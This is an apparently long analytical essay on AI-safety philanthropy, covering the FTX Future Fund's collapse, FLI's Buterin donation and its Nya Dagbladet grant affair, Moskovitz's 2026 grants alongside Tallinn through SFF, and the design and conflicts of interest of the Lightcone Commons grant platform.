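Several people said afterwards that there had been warnings. In a comment under the resignation letter, Kerry Vaughan, whose friends in effective altruism included former Alameda employees, discussed his allegation that people in the movement had covered up earlier misconduct by Bankman-Fried. He said he was not accusing the movement's leaders or the fund's team of knowing about the fraud. In March 2023 Time magazine reported that people who left Alameda in 2018 had warned leaders of the movement, including the philosopher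 William MacAskill, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless. MacAskill later joined the Future Fund's team. The people who gave these warnings did not claim to have foreseen a fraud of this size.

The team would probably not have uncovered the fraud. Professional investors put well over $1 billion into FTX and missed it. But a grantmaker doesn't need proof of a crime to depend less on a donor. The team could have asked Bankman-Fried to put a year's money in a separate account before it promised grants. This would have protected grantees from an ordinary business failure, though a bankruptcy court could still have reclaimed stolen money. The team could also have asked for independently audited accounts of Alameda, and promised less if he refused.

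The people best placed to ask such questions had reasons to avoid them, since the team worked for Bankman-Fried and the grantees wanted his money. Tallinn's grantees are in a similar position, although his wealth comes from several investments and SFF has paid grants for years.

### Buterin's gift

FLI was a small charity before 2021. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of FLI's tax filings, lists contributions of $0.5 million in 2020 and $670.5 million in 2021. Almost all of the increase came from Buterin, who donated a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

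According to Fortune (2021), the anonymous creator of Shiba Inu said he had given Buterin half of all the coins in existence because he thought they would gain value as long as Buterin did not sell. In May 2021 Buterin started giving them away. After he donated about 10% of the available coins to a Covid relief fund in India, the price fell by a third.

The same thing limited what FLI could get, because selling a large holding pushes its price down. FLI lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* shows a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022. Subtracting both gives a rough estimate of what the gift was really worth:

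$670.5 million − $123.6 million − $150.8 million = $396.1 million

These figures include some smaller gifts and other investments, but they suggest that FLI realized about 60% of the value it first recorded. The amount realized was still nearly twice the total given in the SFF rounds listed earlier, from 2019 to 2026.

Most of the money soon left FLI's accounts. FLI granted $372.7 million to charities in 2022 and ended the year with $11.6 million. A large part probably went to related organizations that hold it as an endowment. FLI's *Financial Statements* show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. The foundation is not part of Lightcone Infrastructure.

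FLI therefore hardly needs anyone's approval to keep operating. According to its *Finances* page, Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions, and FLI accepts no money from governments, big technology companies or AI developers. Buterin also cannot take back the gift he made in 2021. This independence protects FLI from pressure, but it also removes a check that applies to most charities, including Lightcone.

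Tallinn also has some influence at FLI, as a co-founder and one of its five directors. FLI publishes an index of safety grades for AI companies, including Anthropic, in which he invested. FLI says that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

### What the money paid for

FLI's best-known campaign cost relatively little. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major developer paused, but the letter brought the idea of a pause into ordinary political debate. A charity with a budget of $500,000 could have published the letter. The gift mattered more for what came afterwards, including permanent policy staff in Washington and Brussels. Future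 of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) claims some credit for the EU's AI Act, though many other groups could also claim some.

In October 2025, FLI's Statement on Superintelligence went further, calling for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. While Good Ventures had hesitated over some right-of-center AI advocacy, FLI made conservatives a prominent part of its coalition.

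FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. In February 2026 it began an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) gave the campaign's budget as up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The maximum was more than thirteen times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years. In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counselors and collecting reports of harm from AI.

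The same month, FLI helped launch *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several religious groups and PauseAI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists some of the declaration's demands, such as labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. More than 650 leaders and advocates later met at an assembly in Washington.

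It is hard to tell how much difference these campaigns have made. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported that 83% of Americans polled agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Few people would disagree with that statement, so the poll doesn't show that respondents would support a particular law. World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026, but many people outside FLI had also been pressing governments for this. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on FLI's behalf but asked for practical solutions.

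A scandal could also hurt FLI more than it would hurt a charity that only paid for research, because FLI needs teachers' unions and churches to sign its declarations. A charity that concentrates on a few risks may still have to protect its reputation if its work depends on a broad coalition.

### The offer to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation

Before most of these campaigns, FLI had offered money to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, a group that could have broken up such a coalition. The foundation had asked FLI in 2022 to support a media project. It had the same leaders as Nya Dagbladet, a small Swedish news site that Expo, an anti-racist organization in Stockholm, calls pro-Nazi. The site's editor-in-chief had disputed the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and another editor had urged readers to vote for a violent neo-Nazi party.

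FLI makes grants in seven stages. It receives a proposal, vets it, provisionally approves it, tells the applicant, investigates further, sends a contract and pays. The Nya Dagbladet proposal reached the fourth stage in August 2022, when FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, signed a letter of intent for $100,000. The Nya Dagbladet foundation would get the money once it had registered with the Swedish authorities.

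The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) explained that FLI's first check had classified the site as right of center and critical of the establishment. FLI wanted to reach readers of all political views, and the site had criticized the stationing of nuclear weapons in Sweden. FLI also said that people now used extreme labels so casually that many such accusations were open to question. A funder that is willing to be controversial is in particular danger of dismissing true accusations, because it may often have seen critics exaggerate.

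That autumn FLI looked more closely and found that the site endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI told the foundation in November that it would not get a grant, and never paid it anything.

By then the foundation had tried to use the letter to reassure county officials, who doubted that it could survive on its starting funds of about $9,500. In September its chairman told them that an American foundation had approved $100,000. They refused to count money that had not arrived, but the letter was now in a public file, and Expo obtained it through a records request.

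### How FLI responded

Expo contacted Tegmark in mid-December. He replied that FLI had not approved grants to anyone in Scandinavia, and stopped answering once Expo showed him his own letter. FLI later said that Tegmark's mother had died on the day the journalists first contacted him. A law firm then told Expo that FLI had decided against the grant before Expo contacted FLI. Expo published its article on January 13, 2023.

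In its first public statement, the Future of Life Institute complained about Expo's headline and pointed out that the Swedish state had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000. It said it made no apologies for engaging with people across the political spectrum. Four days later it published a much fuller account, in which it expressed deep regret and said its vetting had been insufficient.

Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet, and the site promoted his podcast. Tegmark told VICE World News that the grant would not have funded his brother, who worked for the site without pay. Even if Shapiro would not have profited, the family connection might have made FLI less suspicious of the applicant.

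FLI promised to collect more information about unfamiliar organizations, their staff and their history before advancing a proposal, and to use outside reviewers in some cases. Major universities and groups it already knew well would not need this extra check. Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum suggest that an early check would have worked. Some users who skimmed the news site's front page thought "pro-Nazi" might be an exaggeration, but another soon found the news site's editorial on the Holocaust.

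FLI's account leaves some doubt about whether its process worked as designed. According to critics, the letter said that FLI had approved the grant and would pay promptly after registration, which doesn't sound provisional. In the discussion under *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism guessed that due diligence that late usually covers formalities, such as whether a payment is legal. If so, FLI was lucky to catch the problem then. Withdrawing promised money would also be cruel to ordinary applicants, who might hire people relying on the letter.

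### Internal review, the press and bystanders

FLI's internal review stopped a $100,000 grant to a far-right group. FLI says this happened about a month before any journalist asked about the grant, so the press had no part in the decision. But the public learned of the offer only because of Expo, and FLI announced its new vetting rules only after Expo's article. The Future Fund's reviewers had no similar chance to prevent the FTX disaster.

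Journalists eventually exposed Bankman-Fried, but about nine months too late for the fund's grantees. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk described a leaked balance sheet that showed how much Alameda depended on a token FTX had created. The article started the run on the exchange.

FTX's failure harmed bystanders far more than the Nya Dagbladet affair did. It left groups across several fields short of money, while the affair mainly caused a week of embarrassment. Some forum users feared that the affair would damage effective altruism, although FLI had never been central to the movement. At least one confused FLI with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center whose director, Nick Bostrom, was facing criticism that same week over an old racist email. Shakeel Hashim, who ran communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, demanded an explanation six hours after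 Expo's article appeared and later apologized for his haste. Tens of thousands of people still signed FLI's letter two months later.

CoinDesk and Expo both relied on documents that the donor or funder had not chosen to publish. A letter like Tegmark's from SFF to an American group would normally stay private.

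## Moskovitz's 2026 grants alongside Tallinn

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) main round. His largest grant in the round went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which his foundation had stopped funding after 2024, and he also supported PauseAI Global. Coefficient Giving was expanding its health and animal welfare work at the time, so he had more to protect than before. He and Tallinn chose from the same applications, so the round offers a rare comparison between a donor with a narrow focus and one who supports many causes.

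### What each donor gave

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had forecast $14–28 million for the round but now expects to distribute $63.64 million. The 115 entries in its grant table add up to $63.1 million.

| Entries | Tallinn's grants | Tallinn's matching pledges | Moskovitz's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 with both donors | $14.6 million | $4.5 million | $29.0 million |
| 45 with only Tallinn | $10.5 million | $4.5 million | none |
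| All 115 | $25.1 million | $9.0 million | $29.0 million |

Tallinn's $34.1 million, including pledges, was almost the same as his 2025 total, so nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz. Moskovitz was new to what had been Tallinn's round and made no matching pledges, but he gave more than Tallinn if Tallinn's pledges are excluded.

Every group that received money from Moskovitz also received some from Tallinn, but the proportions varied enormously. These are some of the amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists:

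| Group | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching pledge | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | none | $1,360,000 |
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation | $1,000 | $189,000 | $1,168,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $254,000 | none | $785,000 |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | none | $480,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $429,000 | $650,000 | $3,000 |
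| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | none | none |
| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | none |
| Institute for Family Studies | $295,000 | none | none |
| PauseAI Deutschland | $38,000 | none | none |

Lightcone got more than a tenth of everything Moskovitz gave in the round. His grant was about twice the annual value of Open Philanthropy's last award, and 50% more than Lightcone had said it needed in donations for all of 2026.

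PauseAI Global did better with Tallinn, whose grant to it was his fourth largest. Still, Moskovitz's $480,000 is a lot for a protest group to get from a donor who in 2024 said he belonged to the "less is less" school of PR. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology think tank, got three times as much from Moskovitz as from Tallinn. Whatever limits Good Ventures had placed on conservative AI policy work in 2024 did not apply to this grant.

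### Why Moskovitz is missing from 45 entries

Controversy may explain why Moskovitz's name is missing from a few of the 45 entries that list only Tallinn. Pronomos Capital, for example, received $250,000 for work that included advocacy for self-governing jurisdictions. But the 45 also include METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities; the Centre for the Governance of AI; a laboratory at the Technical University of Munich; and a software verification project at Stanford, a university very unlikely to have worried Moskovitz on reputational grounds.

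The more controversial groups are also weaker evidence than they seem. PauseAI Deutschland and PauseAI Global receive their money through the same Dutch foundation, so Moskovitz had already linked himself to the foundation that hosts the German group. The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative think tank, but the Foundation for American Innovation is more or less one too. A donor who wanted to avoid the AI Futures Project because of its AI 2027 scenario would also have had to avoid Lightcone, which built the scenario's website and claims 30% of the credit.

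Some of the 45 may already have had enough support from Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, for instance, and Moskovitz may not have wanted to fund it again. This can't explain every gap, since he gave $542,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had also supported.

The S-process can also produce gaps. Suppose Tallinn lets both Ann and Ben direct his money, while Moskovitz trusts only Ben. If Ann is the only Recommender who likes a group, the table will show Tallinn as its sole funder, even if Moskovitz has never heard of it. Something like this probably happened. If the two men had divided their money among the Recommenders in the same way, they would have had similar shares of each grant. Instead, Moskovitz supplied less than 1% of the grant money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and over 99% for the Longevity Escape Velocity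 Foundation, which works on reversing aging. They must have relied on different Recommenders or changed some of the results by hand.

Moskovitz's money also seems to have replaced some of Tallinn's. Tallinn's grant to the Foundation for American Innovation fell from $777,000 in 2025 to $254,000, and his grant to FAR AI fell from $200,000 to $7,000, while Moskovitz added $771,000. Tallinn's grant to Lightcone dropped from $661,000 to $178,000, though he may still have been recovering the advance he made for the FTX settlement. A Recommender who expects Moskovitz to pay for most of what a group needs has less reason to spend Tallinn's money on that group.

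Since Tallinn's total barely changed, he spent what he saved on other groups. Moskovitz may therefore have helped some of the 45 indirectly. If Moskovitz pays $500,000 of Lightcone's costs that Tallinn would otherwise have covered, Tallinn has another $500,000 for PauseAI Deutschland or Pronomos. Keeping his name off a group's entry wouldn't fully separate Moskovitz from that group.

### Possible reasons for his return

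SFF's table doesn't give reasons for grants or show the terms Moskovitz agreed to when he joined. His earlier statements and other gifts make some explanations more plausible than others.

He may have become more worried about AI. He had given MIRI $10 million early in 2026, and a donor who expects dangerous systems soon will put a higher value on almost any group that might help. In the spillover formula, a larger V can outweigh the same expected loss. But this would not explain $1,168,000 for research on aging or address his 2024 objection to being responsible for the rationalist community.

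Another possibility is that Moskovitz wanted to give alongside another donor. In 2024 he had hoped that more donors would share the blame for grants and the work of making them, and SFF's table always lists Tallinn before him. Tallinn does share responsibility for funding PauseAI Global, but Moskovitz supplied 94% of the money for Lightcone that didn't depend on matching, so a hostile reporter would still put Moskovitz's name in the headline.

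Delegating to SFF's Recommenders, who do most of the reading, would have saved Moskovitz energy and attention, which he had complained were scarcer than money. He probably also had more time by then, since he had stepped down as chief executive of the software company Asana, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. But he had come to believe that an intermediary does not shield a donor from criticism. If he still believed this, he joined SFF expecting people to hold him responsible for what the Recommenders chose.

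Delegation also can't fully explain the Lightcone grant. By July 2026, about two months before SFF expected to announce its results, Moskovitz had tentatively agreed to put about $5 million through a new platform that Lightcone was building. He knew very well that Lightcone was run by Oliver Habryka, who had told him in 2024 that his combined giving was quite bad for the world.

Moskovitz may have given his own money instead of the foundation's. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) describes Cari Tuna as the one who guides the couple's giving. A separate budget would have let Moskovitz take risks without asking her or Coefficient Giving to defend the results. SFF's table doesn't show whose money it was. It credits Moskovitz by name and doesn't mention Good Ventures, but it also credits Tallinn by name, even when a donor-advised fund pays. For companies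 such as Apollo Research, it specifies the work that the grant is for, as a foundation or donor-advised fund would usually require. Critics probably wouldn't care about the difference, judging by the San Franciscans who blamed Moskovitz for a district attorney because of an unrelated foundation grant.

The most likely explanation is that Moskovitz had become more concerned about AI, the process takes little of his time, and he thought better of Lightcone, or at least tolerated it more. A smaller W does not explain the grants, because Coefficient's other programs were growing. Other things being equal, the spillover formula predicts that this growth would make him more cautious, but he became bolder. This supports his 2024 account that damage to his other programs was never the main obstacle.

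Moskovitz's grants don't show that multi-cause foundations in general have become bolder. He acted alongside Coefficient's usual process, and $29 million is less than 2% of what Coefficient expected to give that year. A program officer there who wanted to fund Lightcone in 2026 might have faced the same resistance as in 2024.

### How Lightcone Commons works

The platform that Moskovitz agreed to try is called Lightcone Commons. Habryka announced it in July 2026 and set out its rules in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). It uses a version of the S-process, but any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, and the plan is to hold a round every three months. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. His tentative list of funders was:

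| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two other individuals | About $300,000 together |

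The donors other than Moskovitz had planned to give about $9.3 million, just short of the amount Tallinn had set as a condition. Moskovitz's $5 million therefore probably secured Tallinn's $10 million as well.

Tallinn's condition works like a matching pledge for the whole platform. It only requires other donors to find the platform worth joining, so Tallinn's share can go to a group none of them likes. Habryka also dropped SFF's special treatment of matching pledges to individual groups, and he wants evaluators to weigh those pledges like any other evidence.

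Each funder ranks projects, evaluators or both in order of funding priority. When two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million and would give a project up to $90,000, while Moskovitz has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. Tallinn pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 and Moskovitz pays $30,000. Moskovitz then covers the remaining $60,000 alone, bringing his total to $90,000. If both had stopped at $90,000, Tallinn would have paid twice as much as Moskovitz despite liking the project no better. The size of a grant is therefore often a poor measure of a donor's enthusiasm.

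The rule fixes how funders split costs, which gives them less reason to wait for others to give first. Lightcone Commons points out that charitable funders usually want to go last, so that others pay for the projects everyone likes and they can save their money for the ones only they care about. A funder can still cheat by pretending not to like a popular project, but the other funders can see its ranking and may notice.

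The platform is also meant for applicants that other funders avoid. According to its website, funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees". No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make. Lobbying groups, companies and individuals can all apply, and they do not need an early grant from a Speculator to get full consideration. Habryka cited the grant to Pronatalist.org as an example of the range of Tallinn's giving and did not suggest that it had been a mistake.

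Faster grants would most help a group in the position of the Center for AI Policy, which closed before SFF's round could have paid it. One commenter calculated that applicants to Lightcone Commons might wait two to five months. Habryka replied that the average should be closer to two after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. Funders can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round refills the budget.

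The funders had settled the first round by November 2026, and the platform published a report on the grants. The grants are too recent to show whether the evaluators chose well. Long before that is clear, Moskovitz and Tallinn will have to decide whether to continue.

### More funders and the same few judges

Funders at Lightcone Commons can see much more of one another's decisions than the public can see of SFF's. They can read every application and almost every evaluation before committing money, and they can watch recorded debates between evaluators. By default, all funders and evaluators can also see each evaluator's ranking. A donor who thinks a colleague has misjudged a group can object while the grant can still be changed. Evaluators may use pseudonyms, but Habryka expects few funders to trust someone they can't look up, which should discourage the anonymity common at SFF.

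Funders must also send the money within two months of locking in their grants, and any funder that fails to do so can never take part again. This rule would deter a careless donor, but it would not have helped the FTX Future Fund's grantees, because a bankrupt donor could not fund later rounds anyway.

Outsiders might catch a different kind of mistake, but they see much less. Applicants can't read what evaluators wrote about them, so a group that loses funding over a false rumor may never get to correct it. The Center for AI Policy had this problem with several funders, and on a shared platform one mistaken comment could reach all of them in an afternoon.

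Habryka also relaxed some of SFF's internal checks. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons can skip meetings and any applications outside their expertise, while SFF's Recommenders had to get through more than 200 applications in 2026. Letting evaluators skip applications probably produces better-informed judgments, since nobody can understand 200 organizations in a few weeks. But it also raises the chance that only an enthusiast will look closely at an odd project.

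The people doing the judging are mostly familiar. Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round:

- Zvi Mowshowitz
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI
- Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI
- Caleb Parikh, who runs both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund
- Elizabeth Van Nostrand, whose podcast had given Habryka a platform to criticize Open Philanthropy
- Habryka himself

Four of the seven had already served SFF as Recommenders or Speculators. Van Nostrand's podcast co-host, Timothy Telleen-Lawton, was one of the smaller funders. Two of the institutional funders, with about $4 million between them, had the same manager.

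When several people like these approve a group, their approvals are weaker evidence than the same number from people who don't know one another, because they read the same websites, know the same applicants and can see one another's notes before finishing their own rankings. Discussion corrects factual errors, but it also spreads opinions. They would probably be quicker than most foundation staff to notice a flawed argument about AI, but slower to notice that an ordinary voter would find a project absurd. Any funder may bring its own evaluators, and someone from a global health charity or a state legislature would therefore be a useful addition.

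The two largest donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, may also share a financial weakness. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both have much of their wealth tied to AI. Both took part in Anthropic's first major investment round. Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A group that had replaced half of Tallinn's support with Moskovitz's might think it had diversified, then lose both at once. A commenter on Chen's draft thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI progress had stalled. The group would still have to pay its staff, however. The shared investments could also affect which groups the donors favor, though in 2026 both funded PauseAI Global's campaign to stop the leading AI companies' most advanced work.

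In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young worried that AI safety might be returning to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022, and asked how Lightcone Commons could make it go better this time. Young wanted someone to set up a system for reporting misconduct, but did not know how to prevent a chilling effect. Chen suggested an "AI safety court" that would hear cases such as the accusations against Nonlinear, so that event organizers and others could rely on its findings. With such a court, funders would not have to either ignore an accusation or investigate it separately. But the court would probably depend on Tallinn and Moskovitz for money, which would make it awkward to judge a complaint about a group they favor.

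### Lightcone as host and grantee

Lightcone now runs a grantmaking platform for the two donors who recommended the most money for Lightcone in SFF's 2026 round. Habryka personally invites most of the evaluators and is one himself. His staff give each application several ratings of one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One commenter asked whether this would steer money toward groups the staff liked. If the funders can't agree on a final set of grants, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder, though he considers this very unlikely. His announcement doesn't mention any equivalent of SFF's recusal rule.

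The platform also has a financial interest in how much its funders give. Funders pay 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow, with discounts for the largest donors. Lightcone would earn up to $600,000 from a $20 million round and up to $2.4 million from four such rounds a year, more than the $2 million in donations it needed for 2026. Some of that would go toward running the platform. An evaluator who directs $3 million would earn $60,000.

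These fees could make Lightcone less dependent on grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz, but the two men would still be its most important customers. Evaluators earn more when funders trust them with more money, so they have a reason to tell funders what they want to hear. The FTX Future Fund's payments to regrantors created a similar problem. A flat fee per round would weaken this incentive, though it might attract people who do as little work as possible.

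Funders have some protection against a biased host. They can choose projects without following any evaluator, pay grantees directly and leave whenever they like. Lightcone would suffer badly if Tallinn or Moskovitz left, but smaller groups competing with it for the same money don't have that leverage. Their best protection would be an evaluator willing to tell both donors that Lightcone already has enough money, and Habryka currently chooses most of the people who could tell them that.
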